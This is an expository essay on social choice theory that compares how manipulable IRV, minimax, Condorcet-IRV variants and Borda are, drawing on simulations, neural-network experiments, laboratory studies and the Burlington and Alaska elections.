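An election counts toward the CM rate if some group could have changed the winner, even if the group needed half the electorate, advance knowledge of every ballot and perfect discipline. Voters can seldom meet these conditions. Some researchers defend the rate as a measure of something other than behaviour. Others use measures in which the manipulators are few or poorly informed, and these measures do not always favour the same rules.

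### Regret after the count

De Panafieu and colleagues accept that large groups of voters may find it hard to coordinate, so they interpret coalitional manipulability as the regret a population feels after voting sincerely, rather than as a prediction of strategic voting. In electorate 2, C wins under IRV, but B would have won if eight of A's 40 supporters had ranked B first. All 40 prefer B to C. Once officials publish the ballots, these supporters can see this and regret voting sincerely, even if they never met or saw a poll.

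This answers the complaint that the coalition is unrealistic, because the comparison takes place after the count, when everyone can know all the ballots. Regret may also lead voters to trust the rule less, or vote differently next time, if they learn that voting honestly gave them the candidate they like least.

But the CM rate gives all missed opportunities equal weight, though voters have more reason to regret some than others. When minimax elects B in electorate 1, a supporter of A has less to regret, because burying B would have worked only if almost everyone on A's side had lied.

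The rate also measures regret over sincere ballots, which people may never cast. Under plurality, supporters of a minor candidate often decide before the vote to back a stronger one, so they have nothing to regret afterwards, although they gave up supporting their favourite. Regret is a good reason to prefer a rule with a low CM rate, but predicting how people will vote requires assumptions about how many can act together and what they know.

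### Small groups in large electorates

Suppose that at most g voters can act together, however large the electorate. Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, showed that under Impartial Culture with n voters, the probability that some such group can manipulate the election is of the order of g/√n, until it levels off when g reaches about √n. This holds for IRV, minimax, Copeland's rule, ranked pairs, Schulze and every rule that awards whole-number points by position, as long as the number of candidates is fixed and the electorate is large enough.

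In an electorate of 10,000, a group of five has a chance of about 5 per cent, multiplied by a factor that depends on the rule and the number of candidates. In an electorate of a million, the 5 per cent becomes 0.5 per cent. The square root reflects the typical gap between candidates' totals, as in the earlier results on coalition size. According to *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (2012), the chance rises gradually as the group's size passes through the range around √n.

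Xia's theorem closes the gap between the earlier bounds for a lone voter under IRV, which put the chance between the order of 1/n^67 and the order of 1/√n.

Under the same model, minimax's CM rate approaches 100 per cent as the electorate grows, while the chance that a group of any fixed size can manipulate the result falls to 0. The two results are compatible because the coalitions counted in the CM rate can grow with the electorate. Xia's result is reassuring under any of these rules if the worry is a few schemers in a large association. It does not help in choosing between the rules, because the formula is the same for all of them and the theorem does not give the factors by which they differ.

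Some goals are much harder for a small group, such as electing the candidate with the lowest score. Xia calculates that, under rules other than veto that award points by position, the chance that g voters out of n can do this is of the order of (g/√n)^(m−1) when there are m candidates. The exponent is m−1 because the scores of all the other candidates must be close enough for the group to overcome at once. For ten voters among 10,000, g/√n is a tenth, so with four candidates the chance is of the order of one in a thousand.

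In an electorate that clearly favours one candidate, a small group's chance instead falls exponentially as the number of voters grows.

### Networks that learn to manipulate

A lone voter matters most in a committee, where one ballot often decides the result. But committee members rarely know exactly how their colleagues will vote. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) studied this situation by training over 100,000 neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numbers. They used networks of 26 sizes, assuming that a harder task needs a larger network. The elections had 3 to 6 candidates and 5 to 21 voters. A network chose one voter's ballot, and everyone else voted sincerely.

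They tested eight rules: plurality, IRV, the Borda rule, Black's rule, minimax, Nanson's rule, Split Cycle and Stable Voting. Split Cycle is a Condorcet rule that discards the narrowest victory in every majority cycle and elects whoever has no defeats left. Stable Voting chooses among Split Cycle's winners when there are several.

Each network received the voter's own satisfaction with every candidate and one of six kinds of information about the electorate:

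| Information | What it would be in electorate 2 |
|---|---|
| First places for each candidate | A 40, C 35, B 25 |
| Order of candidates by first places | A, C, B |
| Size of each head-to-head victory | B over C by 30, B over A by 20, C over A by 20 |
| Order of those victories by size | B over C is largest, the other two are equal |
| Winner of each head-to-head contest | B beats A and C, C beats A |
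| Winner if everyone votes sincerely | C under IRV, B under minimax |

To train the networks, the researchers generated elections and used the complete ballots to work out which rankings would have served the voter best. Each network received only its limited information and gave a probability to every possible ranking (720 with six candidates). Training then adjusted it to put more probability on the best rankings, over about 600 rounds on average, in batches of 512 elections. In the tests, each network received new elections and cast its highest-probability ranking, which could be the sincere one.

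The score is the voter's gain over a sincere ballot, divided by the difference in satisfaction between their favourite and least-liked candidates. Suppose a voter's satisfaction is 0.9 with A, 0.6 with B and 0.1 with C. A false ballot that elects B instead of C gains 0.5 out of a possible 0.8, so it scores about 0.63. One that elects C instead of B scores about −0.63. The researchers averaged each network's scores over at least 4,096 elections and compared the averages with those of an ideal manipulator, who knows every ballot and always casts one of the best replies.

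The Borda rule was highly manipulable even when the network was given only the winner of each head-to-head contest, and learning to exploit it took a smaller network than learning to exploit Stable Voting. Black's rule, which falls back on the Borda rule, shared some of this weakness.

IRV resisted most networks well, although an ideal manipulator could profit more from it than from minimax or Split Cycle. The exception was that a network given only the sincere winner could achieve 30 to 40 per cent of the ideal manipulator's profit under IRV, while the average profit under minimax and Split Cycle was negative or barely positive. A likely reason is that voters whose least-liked candidate is winning lose nothing by trying another ballot. Under IRV they can compromise on their second choice, but compromising rarely helps under minimax.

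The results also depended on which of three models generated the elections: a uniform model (each voter's satisfaction with each candidate is random), a Mallows model or a two-dimensional spatial model. In the spatial model, even the best networks failed to profit under minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson's rule. In the other two models, large enough networks could profit under all eight rules when given only the head-to-head winners. With that information, they did slightly better against minimax and Split Cycle than against IRV.

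Taking the three models together, Holliday and colleagues judge minimax and Split Cycle the least manipulable of the eight rules. This is strong evidence against the Borda rule for committees, but the case for minimax over IRV depends more on what members know.

Such details affect other results too. With six candidates, knowing the first-place totals helped a manipulator little except under plurality. Stable Voting was barely manipulable with 11 voters but more so with 10, when two candidates can tie head to head. Manipulating Nanson's rule is NP-hard when there can be any number of candidates, yet networks learned to manipulate it profitably with at most six. As the number of candidates rose from three to six, the ideal manipulator's profit increased, but the networks achieved a smaller share of it.

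### Why minimax does better with a lone manipulator

IRV had lower CM rates than minimax in most models, so the two measures give conflicting results. The voter model cannot fully explain this, because rankings in the uniform model follow Impartial Culture, under which IRV has a much lower CM rate than minimax when there are few candidates.

A rule's resistance to strategic voting depends partly on how many voters manipulate together. Under minimax, a large group can often change the result by burying when a lone voter could not, as in electorate 1. Under IRV, one voter in a small committee may be able to change the winner. Suppose four members of a committee rank A>B>C, three rank B>C>A and four rank C>B>A. IRV eliminates B and elects C by 7 to 4. If one of A's supporters ranks B first, A is eliminated with three first places and B beats C by 7 to 4. Minimax elects B on the original ballots,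 because B beats each rival by 7 to 4. No single member can change that result, since one ballot can only narrow a victory to 6 to 5.

Small committees probably make this problem worse for IRV. With 11 voters and six candidates, candidates average fewer than two first-place votes each, so a single ballot can often decide who is eliminated, which rarely happens in a large electorate. Carrasco and colleagues found that, of the rules they compared, IRV was the least manipulable by a lone voter in a large electorate, so minimax's advantage in committees may not carry over to bigger elections.

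The scores also differ from the CM rate in that a network's average rises with the size of the gain and falls when a ballot backfires.

### Expected gains in large elections

Voters in a national election have polls but do not know the result. Eggers and Nowacki (2024), in *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, measured how much such a voter can expect to gain by casting the best available ballot instead of a sincere one. Using 160 election surveys covering about 220,000 voters, they calculated each voter's expected gain under plurality and IRV, varying how accurately voters could predict the result and how many others voted strategically.

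When voters had fairly precise expectations and few others were strategic, the average gain was about five times as large under plurality as under IRV. The gap widened when expectations were less precise and strategic voting was more common. The main conclusions also held when the voting rule could affect voters' preferences or the number of parties.

IRV did worse than plurality on another measure, the share of voters who could benefit from strategic voting. When voters had precise expectations and everyone else was sincere, this share was larger under IRV, though each of these voters gained less. As a hypothetical example, if 20 voters in a hundred could gain 10 units each under plurality and 40 could gain one unit each under IRV, twice as many voters could gain under IRV, but the average gain across all hundred voters would be five times as high under plurality.

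Opportunities under IRV tended to disappear as other voters became strategic, possibly because a few strategic voters can be enough to change the result. In electorate 2, once eight of A's supporters rank B first, B survives the first round and beats C, so the other 32 have no reason to join them. Under plurality, voters who desert a candidate can encourage others to do the same. If three of C's ten supporters switch to B in electorate 1, B leads A by 47 to 46. The remaining seven then see a closer race between A and B, with C even further behind.

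Baltz (2023), in *The probability of casting a pivotal vote in an Instant Runoff Voting election*, seems to disagree. He derives the probability that one ballot changes the winner under IRV, for any number of candidates, and estimates that it is very similar to the probability under plurality. He takes this as a sign that neither rule gives voters more reason to be strategic than the other. His derivation assumes that candidates' totals in different rounds are independent, which he admits is not entirely reasonable.

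The conclusion does not follow even if the estimate is right. Baltz compares casting a ballot with staying at home, while Eggers and Nowacki compare the best ballot with a sincere one. In a two-candidate election, one vote can decide the result, but a voter can never gain by voting insincerely. IRV could give voters as many chances to be decisive as plurality does, but fewer reasons to misrepresent their preferences. The gain over a sincere ballot is therefore more relevant when choosing a rule for its resistance to strategic voting.

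Uncertainty also deters campaigns from complicated plans. Deshpande, Garg and Jacobson (2024) give an example in *Optimal Strategies in Ranked Choice Voting*. In a 2020 contest for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, Engardio lost the final round to Melgar and would have needed 2,192 more first-place votes to win. Engardio would also have won if the third-placed candidate, Nguyen, had received 798 more, because Melgar would then have been eliminated before the final round. But with more than 1,606 extra votes, Nguyen would have beaten Engardio in the final round. Deshpande and colleagues prove that when a campaign is unsure of the result, it can add ballots without risking harm to its candidate only if they rank the candidate first.

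### How people vote

Voters may miss opportunities that a computer would find, or cast insincere ballots that do not help them. Blais, Laslier and colleagues (2010), in *Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules*, ran laboratory elections in groups of 21 or 63, with candidates placed along a line. Under plurality and approval voting, the theory of rational voting predicted participants' choices very well. It predicted them poorly under the two-round system, where people relied on rules of thumb, and under IRV, where they mostly voted sincerely. The researchers conclude that people vote strategically when the calculation is not too demanding.

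An earlier version, *Sincere, strategic, and heuristic voting under four election rules*, reports that approval voting elected the Condorcet winner, while the results under plurality and the two-round system depended strongly on previous elections. This agrees with the simulations by Durand and colleagues, in which the first poll largely decided plurality elections.

A later experiment casts doubt on the idea that complexity makes people vote honestly. In *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?*, Dellis and Kröger (2024) grouped each participant with three computerised voters and revealed those voters' ballots in advance, so participants had complete information and only had to work out the best reply. They voted under both IRV and the Borda rule, with three or four candidates, after passing a test on how each rule works. Each set of computerised ballots appeared twice in a row so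 that participants could learn from the first result.

Participants found a best reply less often under IRV than under the Borda rule, and voted sincerely more often. But few ballots under IRV were sincere, even though a sincere ballot was the best choice in three of the six situations tested. Many participants swapped their top two candidates, more often under IRV than under the Borda rule. Others copied the computerised voters.

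Swapping the top two candidates on a ballot can help or hurt the voter. Suppose the participant prefers A to B and B to C. In one situation, the computerised ballots were B>C>A, C>A>B and C>B>A. If the participant votes sincerely, A and B tie for last place, and random tie-breaking gives B a 25 per cent chance of winning and C a 75 per cent chance. Ranking B first raises B's chance to 50 per cent. In another situation, two computerised voters ranked B>A>C and one ranked C>A>B. A sincere ballot gives A a 25 per cent chance of winning, but ranking B first removes that chance by giving B an immediate majority.

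The mistakes cost participants money. They earned less under IRV than under the Borda rule, and more than half of the difference came from how they voted. They would have earned more under IRV if they had cast the same ballots as under the Borda rule. They improved with experience under the Borda rule but not under IRV. But earnings were more equal under IRV, which matters to those who object that strategic voting rewards the skilful.

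Dellis and Kröger chose only situations in which the participant's ballot could change the result, and elections with four voters often produce ties, so their figures do not show how many people would cast insincere ballots in a public election. But they give good reason to doubt that insincere ballots will be rare just because profitable ones are hard to find.

Surveys of real elections pose a different problem. It is hard to decide which votes count as strategic, because people desert a favourite party for many reasons. Blais and Gschwend (2010) remove the most important non-strategic reason and assume that the remaining desertions are mostly strategic. *Who votes more strategically?*, an early version of a British study by Eggers and Vivyan, instead estimates which voters would benefit from a tactical vote, then compares how often those voters and everyone else cast one.

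Estimates of how common strategic voting is can depend greatly on the measure used. If three of C's ten supporters compromise under plurality in electorate 1, strategic voters make up 3 per cent of the electorate but 30 per cent of those with a reason to vote strategically. A low overall share may therefore reflect a lack of opportunities, so it does not show what the same people would do under a rule that offers more. Another difficulty, raised in *From strategic voters to strategic options* (2026), is that research on plurality has concentrated on voters with three options and may overlook strategic voters who prefer someone outside the leading three.

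### Committees, clubs and national elections

The lone-voter measure suits a committee best, and it favours minimax and Split Cycle over the Borda rule. If members vote aloud in turn, the last one knows all the other ballots, so the ideal manipulator's profit is more relevant than a poorly informed network's. That measure also favours minimax and Split Cycle, in this case over IRV.

A club or professional association may contain factions that can organise some of their supporters. In that case, the CM rate should be considered together with how many voters a manipulation needs. In the psychologists' 1976 election, that number was far larger under minimax than under the Borda rule.

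In a national election, most people decide separately and have only polls to go on, so the expected gain is the best measure of how much reason they have to vote strategically. IRV does much better than plurality on this measure. The CM rate still measures regret, and it also gives a useful guarantee, because an election that no fully informed coalition could manipulate is also safe from every smaller group.

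Eggers and Nowacki's comparison does not include minimax or Condorcet-IRV. Extending it to these rules with the same surveys would show whether burying is still worthwhile when voters are unsure of the result and others may bury too. For committees, researchers could train networks to advise groups of two to five members and measure how quickly minimax loses its advantage as manipulators begin to cooperate.

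Evidence about whether people bury rivals will have to come from elections in which burying could work. An experiment could give groups of about 50 voters the same preferences and polls under minimax, IRV and Condorcet-IRV, and record the false ballots and the winners. Associations that already use Condorcet rules could add a confidential survey in which members rate the candidates before voting. Comparing the ratings with the ballots would show how many members bury a rival when they have a reason to, and how many do so when it cannot help them.

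## What resistance to strategy costs

By most counts, coalitions can seldom manipulate IRV, but Durand, whose work explains much of that resistance, notes that IRV fails two tests that many scholars regard as basic. It is not a Condorcet rule, so it can eliminate a candidate who would beat each of the others head to head. It is also not monotonic, so moving the winner up on some ballots can make that candidate lose.

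Supporters of other rules think these failures outweigh the benefit of fewer chances to vote strategically. Their case depends on how often the failures happen and on whether a different rule could avoid them while resisting manipulation equally well.

### More support can make a candidate lose

The following electorate adapts an example from Green-Armytage.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 7 | A>B>C |
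| 8 | B>C>A |
| 6 | C>A>B |
| 2 | C>B>A |

IRV eliminates A, who has 7 first places against 8 each for B and C. A's ballots pass to B, who beats C by 15 to 8. Now suppose the last two voters come to like B best and vote B>C>A. B then has 10 first places, A has 7 and C has 6, so IRV eliminates C instead. C's ballots pass to A, who beats B by 13 to 10.

B lost because two first-place votes moved from C to B. Without those votes, C was eliminated, and B faced A in the final instead of C, whom B would have beaten. Minimax elects B on both sets of ballots.

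### Burlington and Alaska

In electorate 2, IRV eliminates B first, although B is the Condorcet winner. Researchers call this a centre squeeze when the eliminated candidate stands between two rivals who receive most of the first-place votes.

When IRV fails to elect a Condorcet winner, a majority prefers that candidate to the IRV winner and could have elected them by ranking them first. Every such election is therefore open to coalitional manipulation (CM), so IRV's CM rate is an upper limit on how often it fails to elect a Condorcet winner. In the FairVote ballots, that limit is 3.7 per cent.

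Two American elections, one in Burlington, Vermont, and one in Alaska, are known cases. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) gives the figures for Burlington, and *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022) gives those for Alaska.

| | Burlington, mayor, 2009 | Alaska, US House, August 2022 |
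|---|---|---|
| First places among the last three | Wright 3,297, Kiss 2,982, Montroll 2,554 | Peltola 75,799, Palin 58,973, Begich 53,810 |
| Final round | Kiss 4,314, Wright 4,064 | Peltola 91,266, Palin 86,026 |
| Condorcet winner against IRV winner | Montroll 4,067, Kiss 3,477 | Begich 87,859, Peltola 79,451 |
| Condorcet winner against other finalist | Montroll 4,597, Wright 3,668 | Begich 101,217, Palin 63,618 |

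Both elections also show a monotonicity failure. In Burlington, if 450 people who ranked only Wright and 300 who ranked Wright first and Kiss second had instead ranked Kiss first, Wright would have dropped out seven votes behind Montroll, and Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,927. In Alaska, if 6,000 people who voted only for Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have dropped out and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 85,451.

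Some of Palin's supporters would even have done better by not voting, which is known as a no-show paradox. If 6,000 of those who ranked Begich second had stayed at home, Palin would have been eliminated and Begich would have beaten Peltola, whom they liked least. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet rule allows this paradox when there are at least four candidates, so replacing IRV with a Condorcet rule would not rule it out.

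Voters could have corrected both results by compromising. In Burlington, 372 of the 1,513 people who voted Wright>Montroll>Kiss could have elected Montroll by ranking him first. In Alaska, 2,582 of the 34,049 people who ranked Palin first and Begich second could have elected Begich the same way. Alaskans had another chance three months later, when the same three candidates ran again with a fourth who received less than 2 per cent. Palin still finished about 5,000 votes ahead of Begich, and Peltola won again, this time as the Condorcet winner. Graham-Squire and McCune take this as a sign that IRV is hard to manipulate in practice. It is equally a reason not to rely on voters to compromise when IRV would otherwise eliminate the Condorcet winner.

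Burlington repealed IRV after the 2009 election. Darlington (2018), in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, cites the repeal as evidence that ordinary citizens want the Condorcet winner to win. One city's vote is weak evidence for that, since people may have disliked the mayor more than the rule that elected him.

### How often IRV fails

Graham-Squire and McCune examined the ballots from 182 American IRV elections in which no candidate had a majority of first-place votes. All but one had a Condorcet winner, and IRV failed to elect that candidate only in Burlington and Alaska, a rate of 1.1 per cent. In three elections, extra support could have made the winner lose, and in two, a losing candidate could have won with less support.

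These rates would be lower if the count included the hundred or more American elections won in the first round, since neither failure can occur in them. But the search may have missed some monotonicity failures, because nobody has a complete test for them when voters leave candidates unranked.

Other researchers' estimates of how often monotonicity failures occur vary widely. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023) lists four studies that lacked complete ballots and put the share of elections with a failure at zero, 0.028, 1.4 and 1.5 per cent. Two others found less than 1 per cent and between 4.5 and 6.9 per cent, respectively. The study behind the 1.4 per cent figure also found failures in 33 per cent of extremely close elections, so the choice of elections can matter far more than the rule. Another study estimated that 20 per cent of past French presidential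 elections probably had such a failure under the two-round system, but France has held few presidential elections.

The failures occur mostly in close contests, where a small change in support can decide who drops out. They are likely to be rare in a city where one candidate usually leads comfortably and more common in a city with three evenly matched parties.

IRV looks worse in spatial models of divided electorates. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) describes simulations in which Atkinson and colleagues placed each state's voters along a line, using data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. In the simulations for Arizona, IRV winners were on average much further from the median voter than Condorcet winners. Atkinson and colleagues found the gap especially large in highly polarised states, where voters form two camps.

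*Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) examines cases in which instant-runoff voting (IRV) elects the weakest candidate by measures such as the Borda score. This is generally rare in its spatial models, but can become substantially more likely when the electorate is highly polarised, usually through a centre squeeze.

The models and the ballots need not conflict, because moderates who expected IRV to eliminate them may have stayed out of the American elections.

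### What a Condorcet step adds

Condorcet-IRV avoids Condorcet failures and is no more vulnerable to coalitions than IRV. This follows from a theorem by Green-Armytage and colleagues that adding a Condorcet step to a voting rule creates no new opportunities for manipulation if, under the original rule, a majority who know the other ballots can always elect whichever candidate they choose.

The Borda rule meets the condition because some of the majority can cancel each opposing ballot by casting its reverse, which leaves all candidates level, and the rest can then rank their candidate first. Veto fails the condition because if 40 of 100 voters rank A last, the other 60 don't have enough last places to give both B and C more than 40. With three candidates, the rules awarding points by position that fail are those that give second place more than half the value of first. Random ballot also fails.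 These exceptions may matter little in practice, since adding a Condorcet step made no rule more manipulable in the tests by Green-Armytage and colleagues.

Durand, Mathieu and Noirie prove in *Can a Condorcet Rule Have a Low Coalitional Manipulability?* (2016) that, for most familiar rules, modifying the rule to elect the Condorcet winner whenever one exists makes some profiles newly secure against manipulation. With enough candidates, these rules sometimes reject a Resistant Condorcet Winner, a candidate whom every Condorcet rule elects no matter what false ballots a group casts. In those profiles, a majority can manipulate the original rule, but no group can manipulate the modified one.

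Strategic voting can defeat a Condorcet winner even under a Condorcet rule. Suppose three voters submit the rankings A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B. These form a cycle, so the rule needs some other way to pick a winner. If it picks A, then a first voter whose true ranking is A>C>B has a reason to vote strategically. C is the Condorcet winner when everyone votes honestly, but the first voter can elect A by voting A>B>C and creating the cycle. The same argument works if the rule picks B or C.

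Adding a Condorcet step keeps a monotonic rule monotonic, but it cannot make a non-monotonic rule monotonic. The electorate of 23 voters had a cycle both before and after the two voters changed their minds, so Condorcet-IRV fails there just as IRV does. The step does prevent any failure in which a Condorcet winner exists both before and after the change, because a Condorcet winner who moves up on some ballots is still the Condorcet winner.

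This accounts for most of the known American cases. Graham-Squire and McCune found a monotonicity failure in either direction in four elections, and three of these had a Condorcet winner whom the changed ballots would not have displaced. The fourth, a 2021 council election in Minneapolis, had no Condorcet winner. Worlobah beat Arab by 4,056 to 4,037, Arab beat Gordon by 4,324 to 4,099, and Gordon beat Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635. Condorcet-IRV would have elected Worlobah, as IRV did, and Worlobah could have lost by gaining first-place votes from Arab.

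### Four refinements of Condorcet-IRV

When there is no Condorcet winner, Condorcet-IRV can make a poor choice. In the earlier example where three clones replaced B, each clone beat both A and C, but the clones beat one another in a cycle and the rule elected C. To prevent this, four variants use the Smith set, the smallest group of candidates who all beat everyone outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that candidate. In the clone example, the set consists of the three clones, and all four variants elect one of them.

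- Benham eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places until one of those left beats all the others head to head.
- Woodall runs an ordinary IRV count and elects the member of the Smith set who survives longest.
- Smith-IRV removes everyone outside the Smith set and runs IRV among the rest.
- Tideman also starts by removing everyone outside the Smith set, but works out the set again after each elimination.

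These rules can disagree when there are four candidates. Suppose six voters rank D>A>B>C, five rank B>C>A>D and four rank C>A>B>D. A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. Smith-IRV and Tideman remove D, whose ballots pass to A, and A wins. Benham and Woodall keep D in the count, so A has no first places and is eliminated first, and B wins.

Under Benham and Woodall, a candidate who loses to every other candidate head to head can still affect the result. Under Smith-IRV and Tideman, adding voters who support only the winner can make that candidate lose. In one of Green-Armytage's examples, eight voters rank A>C>B>D, three B>A>C>D, seven C>B>D>A and five D>B>A>C, and A wins. If two more people vote for A alone, A beats D head to head and D leaves the Smith set. The five ballots that rank D first now count for B from the first round, and B wins.

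The table lists each rule's properties. The last two columns show how often a group could manipulate the result by casting identical ballots, in spatial models with 99 voters and five candidates.

| Rule | Elects Condorcet winner | Winner always in Smith set | Monotonic | Ignores candidates outside Smith set | Safe from new ballots for winner alone | Manipulable, four dimensions (%) | Manipulable, one dimension (%) |
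|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | No | No | No | No | Yes | 6.8 | 48.7 |
| Benham, Woodall | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | 4.8 | 48.7 |
| Smith-IRV, Tideman | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | 4.9 | 51.2 |
| Minimax | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | 41.3 | 55.0 |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 41.3 | 56.0 |

In four dimensions, the variants are slightly harder to manipulate than IRV and far harder than the monotonic Condorcet rules, but their advantage over minimax nearly disappears in one dimension. They also give losing candidates less reason to withdraw than IRV does. With 27 candidates in the four-dimensional model, 53 per cent of elections under IRV have a loser who could improve the result by withdrawing, compared with about 4 per cent under the variants.

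### Accepting more manipulation to keep monotonicity

Durand asks which rule people should choose if they insist on a property that IRV lacks, such as monotonicity. The thresholds he calculated suggest minimax, ranked pairs or Schulze. Their CM rates are almost identical, so the choice among them depends on other criteria.

Darlington prefers minimax, which won by wide margins in five kinds of simulation he designed to test how well rules pick the best candidate. He argues that strategic voters pose little danger to it because they would need special circumstances, such as a majority cycle, a group about as large as the margin they want to overcome, and accurate knowledge of the other ballots. A wrong guess could leave them worse off. Electorate 1 is consistent with the need for a large group, since burying B required nearly all of A's voters.

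Darlington's case for minimax is weaker on the rule's own failures. He dismisses eight of them, including the no-show paradox, while treating a failure of monotonicity as a reason to reject other rules. Minimax can also elect a candidate who loses to every other candidate one-on-one, as it did with A in the example with three clones of B. Ranked pairs and Schulze never do this. Darlington rejects Schulze because he thinks the average citizen could not understand or explain it. That objection has less force against ranked pairs, which a voter can follow as a list of victories from largest to smallest.

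A rule can be monotonic without being a Condorcet rule. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, tested five versions of the Borda rule on 421 American elections. All five are monotonic, but voters could have gained by compromising or by leaving candidates unranked more often than under IRV. Replacing IRV with one of these rules to gain monotonicity is therefore a poor choice for anyone who also wants to limit strategic voting.

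### Counting and explaining the result

Plurality and approval voting are easy to count because each polling station can report one total for each candidate. Minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze need head-to-head totals, which are the number of voters who prefer each candidate to each other candidate. With five candidates, there are 20 of these. Polling stations can still count separately and add their figures. Under IRV, no station can transfer ballots until officials know who has the fewest first places across the whole electorate. Condorcet-IRV usually needs only the head-to-head totals, since most elections have a Condorcet winner, but officials must be ready for an IRV count.

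Simple ballots are easier to count but record less about voters' preferences. A plurality ballot records only a first choice, and an approval voter who approves of both A and B cannot show which they think is better. Darlington considers such ballots unacceptable for this reason. Someone who thinks voters will trust only a count they can check themselves may still prefer them.

IRV is not especially easy to explain either. After losing in Alaska, Palin called it "crazy," "convoluted," and "confusing." In 95 of the 182 elections that Graham-Squire and McCune studied, the winner's final total was less than half of all votes cast, because many ballots ranked neither finalist, yet campaigners often say that IRV guarantees majority support. Limits on how many candidates voters may rank made totals below half more common, with 57 in the 72 elections where such limits prevented complete rankings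 and 38 in the other 110.

### Weighing the properties

Condorcet-IRV and its variants are better than IRV for someone who wants a Condorcet winner to win, and they do not give coalitions more opportunities to manipulate the result. The main remaining arguments for plain IRV are that it is familiar and that it gives nobody a reason to bury a rival. People who worry more about burying than about an occasional centre squeeze can reasonably keep IRV.

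Monotonicity is harder to weigh. Someone who regards it as a basic condition of fairness will reject the whole IRV family, however rare the failures, and choose among minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze. Those who care more about how often failures occur may prefer Condorcet-IRV, because adding a Condorcet step to IRV leaves only one known monotonicity failure in 182 contested American elections, while moving from Condorcet-IRV to minimax raises the CM rate by 13 percentage points in the German surveys.

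Graham-Squire and McCune point out that Maine uses IRV to allocate its presidential electoral votes, where a single failure could do far more damage than in a council election. But a successful manipulation would also do more damage there, so higher stakes alone do not favour either side.
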